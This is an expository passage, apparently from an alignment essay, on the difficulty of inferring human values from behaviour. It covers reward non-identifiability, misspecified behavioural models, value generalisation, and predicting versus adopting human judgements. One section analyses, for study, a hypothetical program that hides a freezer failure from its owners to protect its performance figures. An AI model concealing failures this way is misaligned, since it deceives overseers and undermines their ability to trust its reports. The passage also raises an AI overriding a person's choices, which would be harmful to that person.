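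### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest of the many theories that fit the data, as scientists usually do, does not work for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Take any planner and reward function that fit Leah's behaviour, including the sensible pair. A program that describes the pair also gives us her policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So her policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. And a program for her policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add another short instruction, such as "ignore the rewards and do this". Putting the two steps together,

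K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c is the length of the added instructions. If a full description of Leah's behaviour took a billion bits, the additions might take a few hundred. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than these, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. For example, people offer different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are rational. This suggests that the policy alone does not determine the sensible pair, so describing the pair takes extra information.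 Under the standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If the sensible pair needed only 20 more bits than a degenerate one, its prior probability would be about a million times lower.

This part of the argument is a conjecture and may be wrong. If the brain contains something like a separate planner and reward function, the shortest description of Leah's behaviour might already include both, and the sensible pair would need hardly any extra bits. Even then, the sensible pair would only tie with the degenerate pairs, because the inequality does not depend on the conjecture.

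The opposite goals are just as hard to rule out. If (p, R) fits Leah's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding the minus signs takes almost no extra code, so the two pairs are about equally complex. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their exact opposite, and if it chose the wrong pair for Leah, it would work as hard as it could against her.

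The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is just "0" and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations like reversing a sign or picking the largest number in a short program. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old open problem. This leaves a real gap in the argument, but it offers little way around the result. A language that made the sensible account of Leah especially short would probably need short names for things like weakness of will, and whoever added those names would already be deciding what counts as a mistake.

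Changing the measure of complexity does not seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains even if the measure includes running time as well as length. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but an observer could still say that Leah has no goals on some days and is perfectly rational on the others.

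### Small errors in the model of behaviour

In practice, researchers avoid the degenerate pairs by assuming a particular planner, which they call a behavioural model. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

The sum is over all available options b. Q(a) is the value of option a, including what it leads to, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If cake is worth 2 and fruit is worth 1, a person with a β of 1 chooses cake 73% of the time, and a person with a β of 2 does so 88% of the time.

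Nobody thinks this model is exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied how much its errors matter. They extended the analysis in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They measured the distance between the reward function a learner infers and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order, and opposite reward functions are at a distance of 1.

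An error in β is harmless. If Leah's β is 2 but the learner assumes it is 1, the learner will conclude that she prefers cake to fruit by 2 points instead of 1. Every other difference doubles too, so the ranking stays the same.

Even a very small error in the discount rate, γ, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that, for all the common behavioural models, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be guaranteed, however small the error. At a distance of 0.5, the two functions are almost unrelated.

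For example, suppose a shop gives visitors 910 points of reward when they enter and takes away 1,000 when they leave the next day. If a woman discounts future reward by a factor of 0.91 a day, these cancel exactly, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. A learner that assumes this factor could add both amounts to her reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts, so it would have no evidence against them. But if her real factor is 0.90, the loss counts for only 900 points when she enters, and each visit gains her 10. If everything else in her life is worth a point or two, then under the inferred reward function she should go to the shop instead of doing anything else.

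Small errors about the consequences of actions have a similar effect. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 points is worth nothing on average at even odds, but 20 points if the chance of winning is 51%. A learner that wrongly assumed even odds could add such bets to someone's reward function without detecting that they made any difference.

Real models of people contain such errors. Psychologists have found that people discount future rewards steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones, so any model that assumes a constant rate is wrong. This could explain why someone like Leah might plan at noon to have fruit that evening and then choose cake when the time comes.

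However, these worst-case results show that a nearly correct model can lead to a bad answer, but not how often it does. A learner that avoided reward functions with huge hidden payments would not be misled by the shop. Skalse and Abate similarly concede that another of their proofs, about small errors in the observed behaviour, relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and that such people are probably rare. But they also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models could lead to large errors and that better models reduced them.

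Knowledge of the process that produces human values could help here by showing which reward functions people can have. For example, it could rule out a function that rewards people for entering shops and then punishes them for leaving, because no known human drive works that way.

Skalse and Abate show that even a learner with an exactly correct model can infer a reward function that works well where the person was observed but recommends bad choices elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk by imitation and then had two legs disabled. The ant failed completely when trained with a method whose rewards depended on the original conditions, but learned to crawl when trained with one that separated the reward for moving from the effects of those conditions. The proof that this separation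 works assumes that nothing happens by chance and that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. Human life meets neither condition, so the proof does not guarantee that we can predict people's values in new cases from their behaviour alone.

### People who are still learning

People also get better at pursuing their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning what she likes, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoys each film.

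They first assumed only that the film fan is a no-regret learner. After T choices, her regret is

regret = T × R(best option) − (the total reward she actually received)

and she is a no-regret learner if her regret per choice shrinks towards zero as T grows. An observer can identify the best option for such a person very easily, by guessing whatever she chose last time. In the long run, these guesses do about as well as her own choices.

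But the observer may never learn the rest of her reward function. Suppose she can choose only between thrillers and comedies, and always picks thrillers. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, but she also has none if both are worth ½. The distance between (1, 0) and (½, ½) is about 0.71, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of these cases, however long the observer watches. With more than two genres, an AI might learn that she likes thrillers best and still not know what to recommend when none are showing.

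The observer can learn more if she chooses in the Boltzmann way and her estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. With two options and a β of 1, the difference between their rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of how often she chooses each. If she ends up picking thrillers 73% of the time, the difference is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Her early experiments distort this ratio, but they matter less as she makes more choices. If she learns quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many choices reduce the error about tenfold. The guarantee is weaker for options she rarely chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit of this kind on errors in the estimated rewards, but only conjectured the limits they wanted on errors in predicting her choices.

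Imperfect choices can be useful evidence about what a person values. If she sometimes watches a comedy, we can infer roughly how much less she likes comedies than the alternatives. If she never watched one, we could infer only that she doesn't like them more. But this requires her mistakes to follow a known pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model of her, a Boltzmann learner, is unrealistic because she would eventually have to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

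Both versions also assume a fixed reward function for the person to discover. This fits Byrnes's account, in which innate drives stay much the same while people learn what satisfies them. It fits less well with the acquired incentives that Rigoli and Lennon describe. If the film fan comes to love westerns because her new boyfriend does, her earlier choices would not have revealed this new preference. To predict it, an observer would need to know how people acquire preferences, which is part of the process that generates values.

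### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think their result is a reason to despair. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. The result applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A machine with a small set of these normative assumptions might be able to infer the rest from data. For example, it might assume that people are more likely to regret their mistakes than their successes. If Leah groaned every night over her empty cake plate, this assumption would favour the sensible explanation over its mirror image.

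Economists routinely make assumptions of this kind. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they often assume they know the reward for one option in each situation, then work out the others by comparison. One study of serial fiction assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero to a reader. If readers feel guilty about giving up, the model will fit their behaviour just as well but give the wrong value for reading on. Another study assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. This assumption is hardly controversial, but if somebody had bribed a player to lose, the researchers would have wrongly attributed his serves to strange beliefs about his chances.

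Knowing how human values are produced would give this reply some support. If people understand each other because they inherited similar mental machinery, studying that machinery might reveal their shared assumptions in more detail than they could describe themselves. This would be useful because people's accounts of their values can change with the order in which questions are asked. But it would show only which assumptions people make, and an AI's designers would still have to decide whether to adopt them.

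Even a correct split between planner and reward function could be dangerous. Suppose an AI works out that Leah values fruit and gives in to cake when she is tired. It could get her to eat more fruit by drugging her until she never wanted cake again. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, an AI that maximises that person's reward function gains by overriding their choices whenever it can. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture ideas like self-determination. To avoid this outcome, Leah's reward function would have to include her wish to make up her own mind, and the AI would have to notice it.

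### Learning people's biases from data

A machine could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, inferred people's preferences along with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works only for biases the researchers have thought to include.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues made a more general attempt to learn the planner itself, using a model flexible enough to represent many kinds of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version that could either start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour, or learn the planner from examples that came with the right answers. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps.

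Either version still needs a normative assumption. Suppose researchers watch Leah play chess, assume she wants to win, and find that she rarely looks more than three moves ahead. They could then allow for similar short-sightedness when interpreting her choices about food or money. This would go wrong if she was losing on purpose to please her nephew, or if she plans better at work than at chess. But assuming that a chess player usually wants to win is much safer than assuming that people are rational about everything.

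An account of the process that generates human values would strengthen this approach considerably. If researchers knew how the brain learns and plans, they could model behaviour more accurately and predict which mistakes people would make in untested situations. The work on discount rates suggests that a slightly wrong model could still give a badly wrong answer, so researchers would want to check the answer against other evidence.

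A more ambitious approach treats apparent biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, given how little computation a brain can do. Evolutionary history would then be evidence about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Evidence from inside the brain

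Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what people do, so it leaves open whether evidence about how they decide could help reveal their values. In their example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Here the two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

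If we could read Alice's mind as a computer program, we could tell them apart:

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she uses to estimate her chance of winning | Her cards and those on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| When she calls | The chance is above 50% | The chance is below 50% |

In practice, we could also watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would rely on many normative assumptions about human behaviour to interpret what she did.

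The main difficulty with reading the program is that the patterns in Alice's cortex lack the helpful names that the program's variables have, such as "Bob's behaviour". This is the symbol grounding problem again, but now a scientist scanning her brain has to solve it.

This reply would gain the most from knowledge of the generating process. If researchers knew which innate circuits respond to pain, hunger or the approval of a friend, they could begin to label Alice's concepts by tracing which ones activate those circuits. They could also reject the degenerate explanations as descriptions of the brain. For Leah to be perfectly rational in the degenerate sense, her reward function would need a separate entry for everything she does, whereas Byrnes guesses that the real one would take only thousands of lines. The mirror image would also become less of a problem, because researchers could fix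 the signs by defining a signal as a reward if it strengthens the behaviour that came before it.

However, what strengthens Leah's behaviour may not be what she cares about. Her hypothalamus might reward her for eating sugar every evening, even though she prefers fruit whenever she thinks about it calmly. Sotala faced a similar choice between wanting and liking, and settled it with a normative assumption. A complete map of Leah's brain would show both the craving and the calm preference, and might let us predict exactly when she would act on each, but somebody would still have to decide which one an AI should count as her goal.

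### Whether there are definite values to find

All these replies depend on the assumption that people have values for an observer to find. Alexey Turchin, an AI safety researcher, disputes that assumption in *AI Alignment Problem* (2019). Turchin argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of people but not real objects inside them, and that they are poor predictors of what people do. On this view, there may be no fact about whether Leah really prefers fruit. Turchin recommends being very cautious about the idea of human values in AI safety and paying more attention to methods that do not need it, such as limiting what AI systems can do.

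The impossibility result shows that behaviour does not determine a reward function, but this does not prove Turchin right, because a person may still have a preference that their behaviour does not reveal. When Alice calls Bob's bet, she either wants the money or wants to lose it, even if no observer can tell which. Leah's case supports Turchin more, because she may have one mental process that favours cake and another that favours fruit, and nothing else that makes either one her true preference.

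But an AI could do a lot for Leah without answering this question. A coastline has no exact length, because the length depends on how finely we measure it, but ships can still avoid running aground. Similarly, any sensible account of Leah's values would include that she doesn't want to starve or see her family hurt. Turchin's doubts matter most where sensible accounts differ, as they do about her evening meal.

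Learning more about the process that generates values could support either side. Turchin's view that values are only a manner of speaking would be harder to maintain if people's goals turned out to be stable across moods, companions and ways of asking, and more plausible if small changes in circumstances kept producing different goals. Even in the second case, the process might be more definite than the goals it produces. A machine could learn exactly why Leah wants fruit at noon and cake at eight and still need somebody to tell it which to serve her.

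## Inferring values from other values

Leah's meals at least give an observer some evidence to interpret. There is no such evidence for most of what people care about, because the situation has never come up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He values this but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. He uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting such attitudes from the few that people reveal.

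Even if a machine could interpret everything a person had ever done, it would still have to guess their attitudes to things they had never encountered, such as scorpions, future inventions and disasters that have never happened. The more of the world a machine can change, the more of these attitudes it needs to know. A program that picks the next song needs to know only a person's taste in music, but one that could redesign a city would need to know more of their values.

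Statistics can fill some of the gap. Spotify uses data on other listeners to predict whether people will like bands they have never heard. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for opinions and moral judgements. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the person's values, and a second model used the description to predict the rest of the ratings. On four large datasets, the best descriptions achieved more than 70% of the reduction in prediction error that the original ratings did.

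But the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones. De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics would work for very personal situations, which have few parallels in other people's lives, or for outcomes with no precedent.

### Values that serve other values

In de Font-Reaulx's view, people want one thing because they want another and believe that the first leads to it, so a machine that knew their more basic values and their beliefs could work out the rest. For example, he doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he assumes that the cousin values health and would expect a scorpion to threaten it.

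Scorpions are an easy case because nearly everyone has the relevant values and beliefs. It is harder to predict whether the cousin would want to be cloned. In a prize entry on the same idea, summarised in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, de Font-Reaulx listed assumptions that "could relatively easily be false", including that people predict each other's values accurately.

His formula for the value of an outcome o is

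V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum is over the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The first bracket is what the person expects if o happens, and the second is what they expect if it doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own and may be wrong.

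His main example is a woman called Miriam who is considering a flu vaccine. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 5% with the vaccine and 25% without it, and she dislikes the injection slightly, so r is −0.3. Then

Impact(vaccine, flu) = (−10 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95) − (−10 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75) = −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0

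V(vaccine) = −0.3 + 2.0 = 1.7

A machine could therefore predict that Miriam will want the vaccine without having seen her choose one. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and the vaccine would be worth −0.3 to her. The inference also works backwards. Someone who sees her get the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and predict that she will keep away from a coughing colleague.

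De Font-Reaulx thinks the same reasoning covers unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody has ever reacted to the end of all farming, but a machine should easily infer that people would hate it, because it would ruin so many things they are known to care about.

The probabilities in the formula have to describe what the vaccine causes, not just what tends to accompany it. Suppose hospital staff are more likely than other people to get the vaccine and also more likely to meet someone with flu. Learning that a stranger has had the vaccine might then raise our estimate of her risk, because it makes it more likely that she works in a hospital, not because the vaccine increases her risk. De Font-Reaulx suggests using probabilities that represent an intervention, meaning what Miriam expects would happen if something made her vaccinated without changing the causes of vaccination.

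As written, the formula can also count the same harm twice. Suppose lost wages account for 6 of the 10 points Miriam would lose by having flu. If the sum includes lost wages as a separate outcome, it adds another 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the vaccine seems to be worth 2.9. This is easy to fix, for example by including only the direct effects of the vaccine in the sum.

### What a utility function leaves out

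A utility function would record only that the vaccine is worth 1.7 to Miriam. De Font-Reaulx objects that this discards the reason she wants it. A machine given only the total might keep offering her the vaccine after she became immune, and would have no basis for predicting that she would like a pill with the same effect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a broader objection to treating preferences as basic, whether AI researchers call them "reward" or "utility".

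John Wentworth, a judge of the prize contest, compared de Font-Reaulx's idea to a Bayes net, a diagram that breaks a large table of probabilities into simpler links between variables. He found the idea novel and interesting but said the paper did little to develop it technically.

De Font-Reaulx also argues that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) confuses reward with value. An IRL system that watched Miriam choose the vaccine might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. This can happen, but it is a bigger problem for a bare list of utilities than for IRL in general. An IRL system with a model of what vaccines do can assign the reward to being healthy and treat the injection as a means to it, just as the neighbour explained a series of turnings by a liking for warm rolls. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. But the system would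 have to use Miriam's own model of what vaccines do, which may be wrong.

### Different reasons for the same choice

A man who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx would use what we already know about the man to decide. If he hates anchovies, he probably misread the label. This works well when we have such knowledge, but many combinations of values and beliefs produce the same total in De Font-Reaulx's formula. In the table below, Miriam and two other women all value the vaccine at 1.7.

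| | Miriam | Ana | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the injection itself (r) | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Value of having flu | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Believed risk without the vaccine | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Believed risk with the vaccine | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Total value of the vaccine** | **1.7** | **1.7** | **1.7** |
| Total if she learns that it doesn't work | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Total if she comes to believe the risks are 25% and 5% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

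Ana is less worried than Miriam about catching flu but would mind it twice as much. Chloe likes going for the injection because the nurse is an old friend. All three are perfectly rational, so this ambiguity adds to the one Armstrong and Mindermann found when an observer doesn't know how rational people are. It matters because, as the last two rows show, only Chloe would still go if the vaccine turned out not to work.

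*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers can recover rewards by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Suppose the true risks are 25% and 5%, and a machine is given Chloe's value for flu, −10. It would calculate r as 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3, implying that she dislikes the injection. That value would fit her choice perfectly but lead to the wrong prediction that she would stay at home if the vaccine didn't work.

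A better approach is to infer beliefs and preferences together, as people do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports an experiment in which people explained somebody's choice of where to eat, without being told what that person liked or knew. The researchers' model could also represent the most common explanations, including that the person had false beliefs.

A machine could also ask people for their reasons. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made 20 choices between pairs of options. In one version, a model suggested three reasons for a choice in ordinary language, and the person confirmed or removed each one. Chloe, for example, could remove "worried about flu". But people do not always know why they want something, and they may easily accept a plausible suggestion.

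Without such help, language models have been poor at finding the value behind a choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed nine models a series of choices in which the preferred value always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that was fair and wrote informally. The test then swapped the styles, so the user had to choose between a harmless but informal assistant and a fair but formal one. The models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Telling them to go by the value raised this to just 33%.

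The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so the result shows which explanation the models favoured, not that they misread the evidence. The models did well on a related task when the researchers told them which values the options represented, which suggests that they struggled to infer the value from the choices.

An AI that correctly inferred a person's values and beliefs would still have to choose between the values the person holds and those they would hold if their beliefs were accurate. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The formula gives one value for smoking with the man's actual beliefs and another with accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which value an AI should act on.

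### Basic values, habit and culture

Explaining values by other values has to stop somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. In the formula, such values go into r, which has to come from some other source. Innate drives are the obvious candidates, but they may not supply a single r. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that people use several systems for learning values. If these systems have different reward functions, no one has a single reward function.

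Values that people absorb from their surroundings are harder to fit into the formula. Nora, who grew up among thrifty people, might value saving because she believes it will win approval or protect her from poverty. But she might still save when she is rich and nobody is watching. The formula can cover this by giving thrift its own positive r. If every custom and habit needs its own r, however, a machine would have to learn them one at a time, and the theory would lose much of its predictive power.

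Nora's mild approval of sobriety is a clearer problem for the formula. In Millidge's account, she acquired it because the preacher always mentioned sobriety and thrift together. She doesn't have to believe that sobriety leads to thrift or anything else she wants, so sobriety's impact would be 0. The formula could only record her approval as another basic value, without explaining it.

De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience in which calculations of expected value explain motivation well. This is good evidence that people make such calculations, but it does not show that all their values come from them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that most moral judgements are driven by quick intuitions rather than by deliberately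 comparing the options with one's values. Such an intuition could reflect either an earlier calculation or years of hearing the preacher.

De Font-Reaulx has since changed his account of what is basic. In a talk, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), he considered two common views of what reward consists of. If it consists of innate signals, such as those from food and sex, then science and love are only ways to get more of these signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. If it consists of achieving goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem, we still have to explain how they acquired those goals, since learning normally requires already having a goal.

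He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. The brain estimates this quantity and tries to maximize it. Reflection can also change the estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

This fits Nora's case fairly well, since her approval of sobriety could be a poor estimate that she picked up by association and never checked. But it makes r harder to find, because even a complete map of the innate signals would give a machine only clues to what she ultimately wants. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in controlling motivation, and allows that nothing in the world may correspond to it, as when a man devotes his life to holiness but holiness doesn't exist.

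### Learning several named values at once

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of named values instead of searching for basic ones. Their method first learns what each value means in a particular setting, using comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then infers from a person's behavior how much weight they give each value.

In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the totals are

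city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value that matters more to him. A machine that had learned only that he prefers efficiency would wrongly predict that he takes the city route.

The method was tested on two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people at almost any risk). The method recovered the weights they gave these two values almost exactly, learning 0.401 and 0.601 for a firefighter whose real weights were 0.4 and 0.6. It also predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

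The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly and predicted at least 95% of their preferences between other routes, but it sometimes got the weights wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One driver's real weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the method learned | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

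This driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so his choices looked partly motivated by sustainability. Observing more trips would not have helped, because the researchers had given the method each driver's complete policy instead of a sample of trips.

The error could matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road takes 1.5 units of time and 1 of fuel, the old road takes 1 of time and 3 of fuel, and the two are equally comfortable. The driver's real weights give costs of about 1.0 for the new road and 0.67 for the old one, so he would stay on the old road. The learned weights give 0.82 and 0.89, so a machine using those weights would send him down the new road.

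The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means and choose rationally according to their weights. Real people may do neither, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results would extend to real data. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sorts people into groups with similar weights, so it can represent a society whose members disagree about priorities. It still assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, and its tests are also simulations.

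Both versions list the values without recording whether one serves another. A driver might give weight to saving fuel because he worries about the climate or because he pays for the petrol. If his employer started paying for it, a machine could not tell from the weights alone whether he would still choose the route that uses less fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest adding a hierarchy of values, which could include the kind of links that de Font-Reaulx wants a machine to learn.

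## Predicting human judgements compared with holding human values

A machine that had learned the Shanghai driver's real weights could use them to choose good routes for him or to tell a chain of petrol stations how long a detour he would put up with. Its knowledge of his values would be equally accurate in both cases.

A system predicts human judgements if it can forecast what people would approve of. It adopts them if it uses those forecasts to make its choices, taking the approved option even when another would serve its other aims better. In the case for learning the process that generates human values, premise 3 requires only prediction, but premise 4 requires something like adoption.

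A simple scoring rule shows the difference:

score(a) = T(a) + w × A(a)

Here T(a) is how much option a helps the system with its task, A(a) is its forecast of people's approval on a scale from −1 to 1, and w is the weight given to that forecast. Suppose a program runs a cold store and a freezer fails overnight. Hiding the failure would protect the program's performance figures, so T is 5 for hiding and 0 for reporting. The program correctly predicts that people would approve of reporting (A = 1) and disapprove of hiding (A = −1).

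| Weight on approval (w) | Score for hiding | Score for reporting | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Hides the failure |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Hides the failure |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Reports it |

All three versions make the same forecast, so researchers can't distinguish them by testing their forecasts. They have to give the program an incentive to do the wrong thing and see what it does. Passing that test shows only that w was large enough to outweigh that particular incentive. If hiding the failure were worth 7, the third version would hide it too, because 7 − 3 = 4, which is more than 3.

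Researchers can learn more by changing the judgement while keeping everything else the same. They could tell the program that the owner has already written off the stock and doesn't want anyone to wake him. The program should then stop sending reports if approval governs its choices, but it will keep sending them if it has only learned to report whenever a freezer fails.

A con man would pass this second test. He watches closely for what his victim would approve of, because her approval gets him her money, so for him approval is part of T. To catch him, researchers need cases where people would disapprove but never find out, like the empty footpath where Daniel keeps the wallet. Such cases are hard to arrange for an AI, because it has to believe that nobody is checking. Ruth would pass all these tests, although she isn't thinking about approval. She returns the wallet for its owner's sake,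 and other people approve for the same reason.

### Predicting moral choices

An early study with a very large sample, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), measured only how well models predicted human judgements. It used 12,478,340 decisions from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should kill. In each of these decisions, an empty car had to hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other. The simpler models gave each kind of character a value, added up the values on each side, and predicted the choice from the two totals with the Boltzmann rule, setting β to 1. The researchers compared these models with a neural network, which could combine the details of a dilemma in any way that improved its predictions. They trained every model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

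| Model | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| All people count equally, and all animals count equally | 63.0% |
| Each kind of character has its own value | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for having to swerve and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, with six types of dilemma added | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

None of these models could get near 100% accuracy, because people disagree. If 78 out of 100 visitors save a woman and the rest save a cat, a model that knows only the dilemma can predict at most 78 of their choices correctly. The network overtook the simpler models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions, far more than a laboratory experiment usually collects.

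Agrawal and colleagues looked at the dilemmas where the network did much better than the fourth model in the table. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to spare the woman. Visitors spared her 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simpler model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Under the Boltzmann rule, the simpler model's prediction implies that the woman's side is worth 0.36 less than the cat's, while the visitors' choices imply that it is worth 1.26 more, so the model undervalued her side by about 1.6.

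The researchers fixed this by adding a term for dilemmas between people and animals. After they added similar terms for five other types, such as old against young, the model performed almost as well as the network. The remaining errors suggested another exception, since visitors were less willing to put humans before animals when all the humans were criminals.

Each correction makes the model describe people's verdicts (J in the earlier notation) more accurately. It doesn't explain why people put humans before cats, and the finished model doesn't include a value for a chimpanzee. The model also makes no choices that its predictions could govern. A manufacturer could install it in a car that always protected its passengers, and it would still predict 77% of visitors' answers correctly.

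### Preferences that change during questioning

Averaging over twelve million decisions removes much of the inconsistency in people's answers. But a machine learning one person's moral preferences has to ask that person, whose answers may change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. In one example, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year.

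Each patient has several features, so there are too many possible pairs for anyone to judge them all. Active learning saves time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. One version asks about the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. This works well if the person's preferences stay the same, the model is of the right kind, and the answers contain little noise. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that moral preferences may violate all three assumptions. For example, people's answers to the first few dilemmas can look inconsistent, and they may answer similar cases differently.

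Suppose Priya starts by favouring patients who work longer hours. After ten questions, she decides that this is unfair to people who are too ill to work, and stops counting hours. The computer has already used several questions to measure exactly how much weight she gave each hour, and those answers will still affect what it asks.

Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents like Priya, along with others who made their rule more complicated or replaced it completely. They compared two kinds of active learning with asking about random pairs. When the patients had few features, a Bayesian version, which tracks uncertainty about the person's preferences, recovered quickly and did better than random questions. But when there were many features and the preferences changed drastically, both kinds did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.

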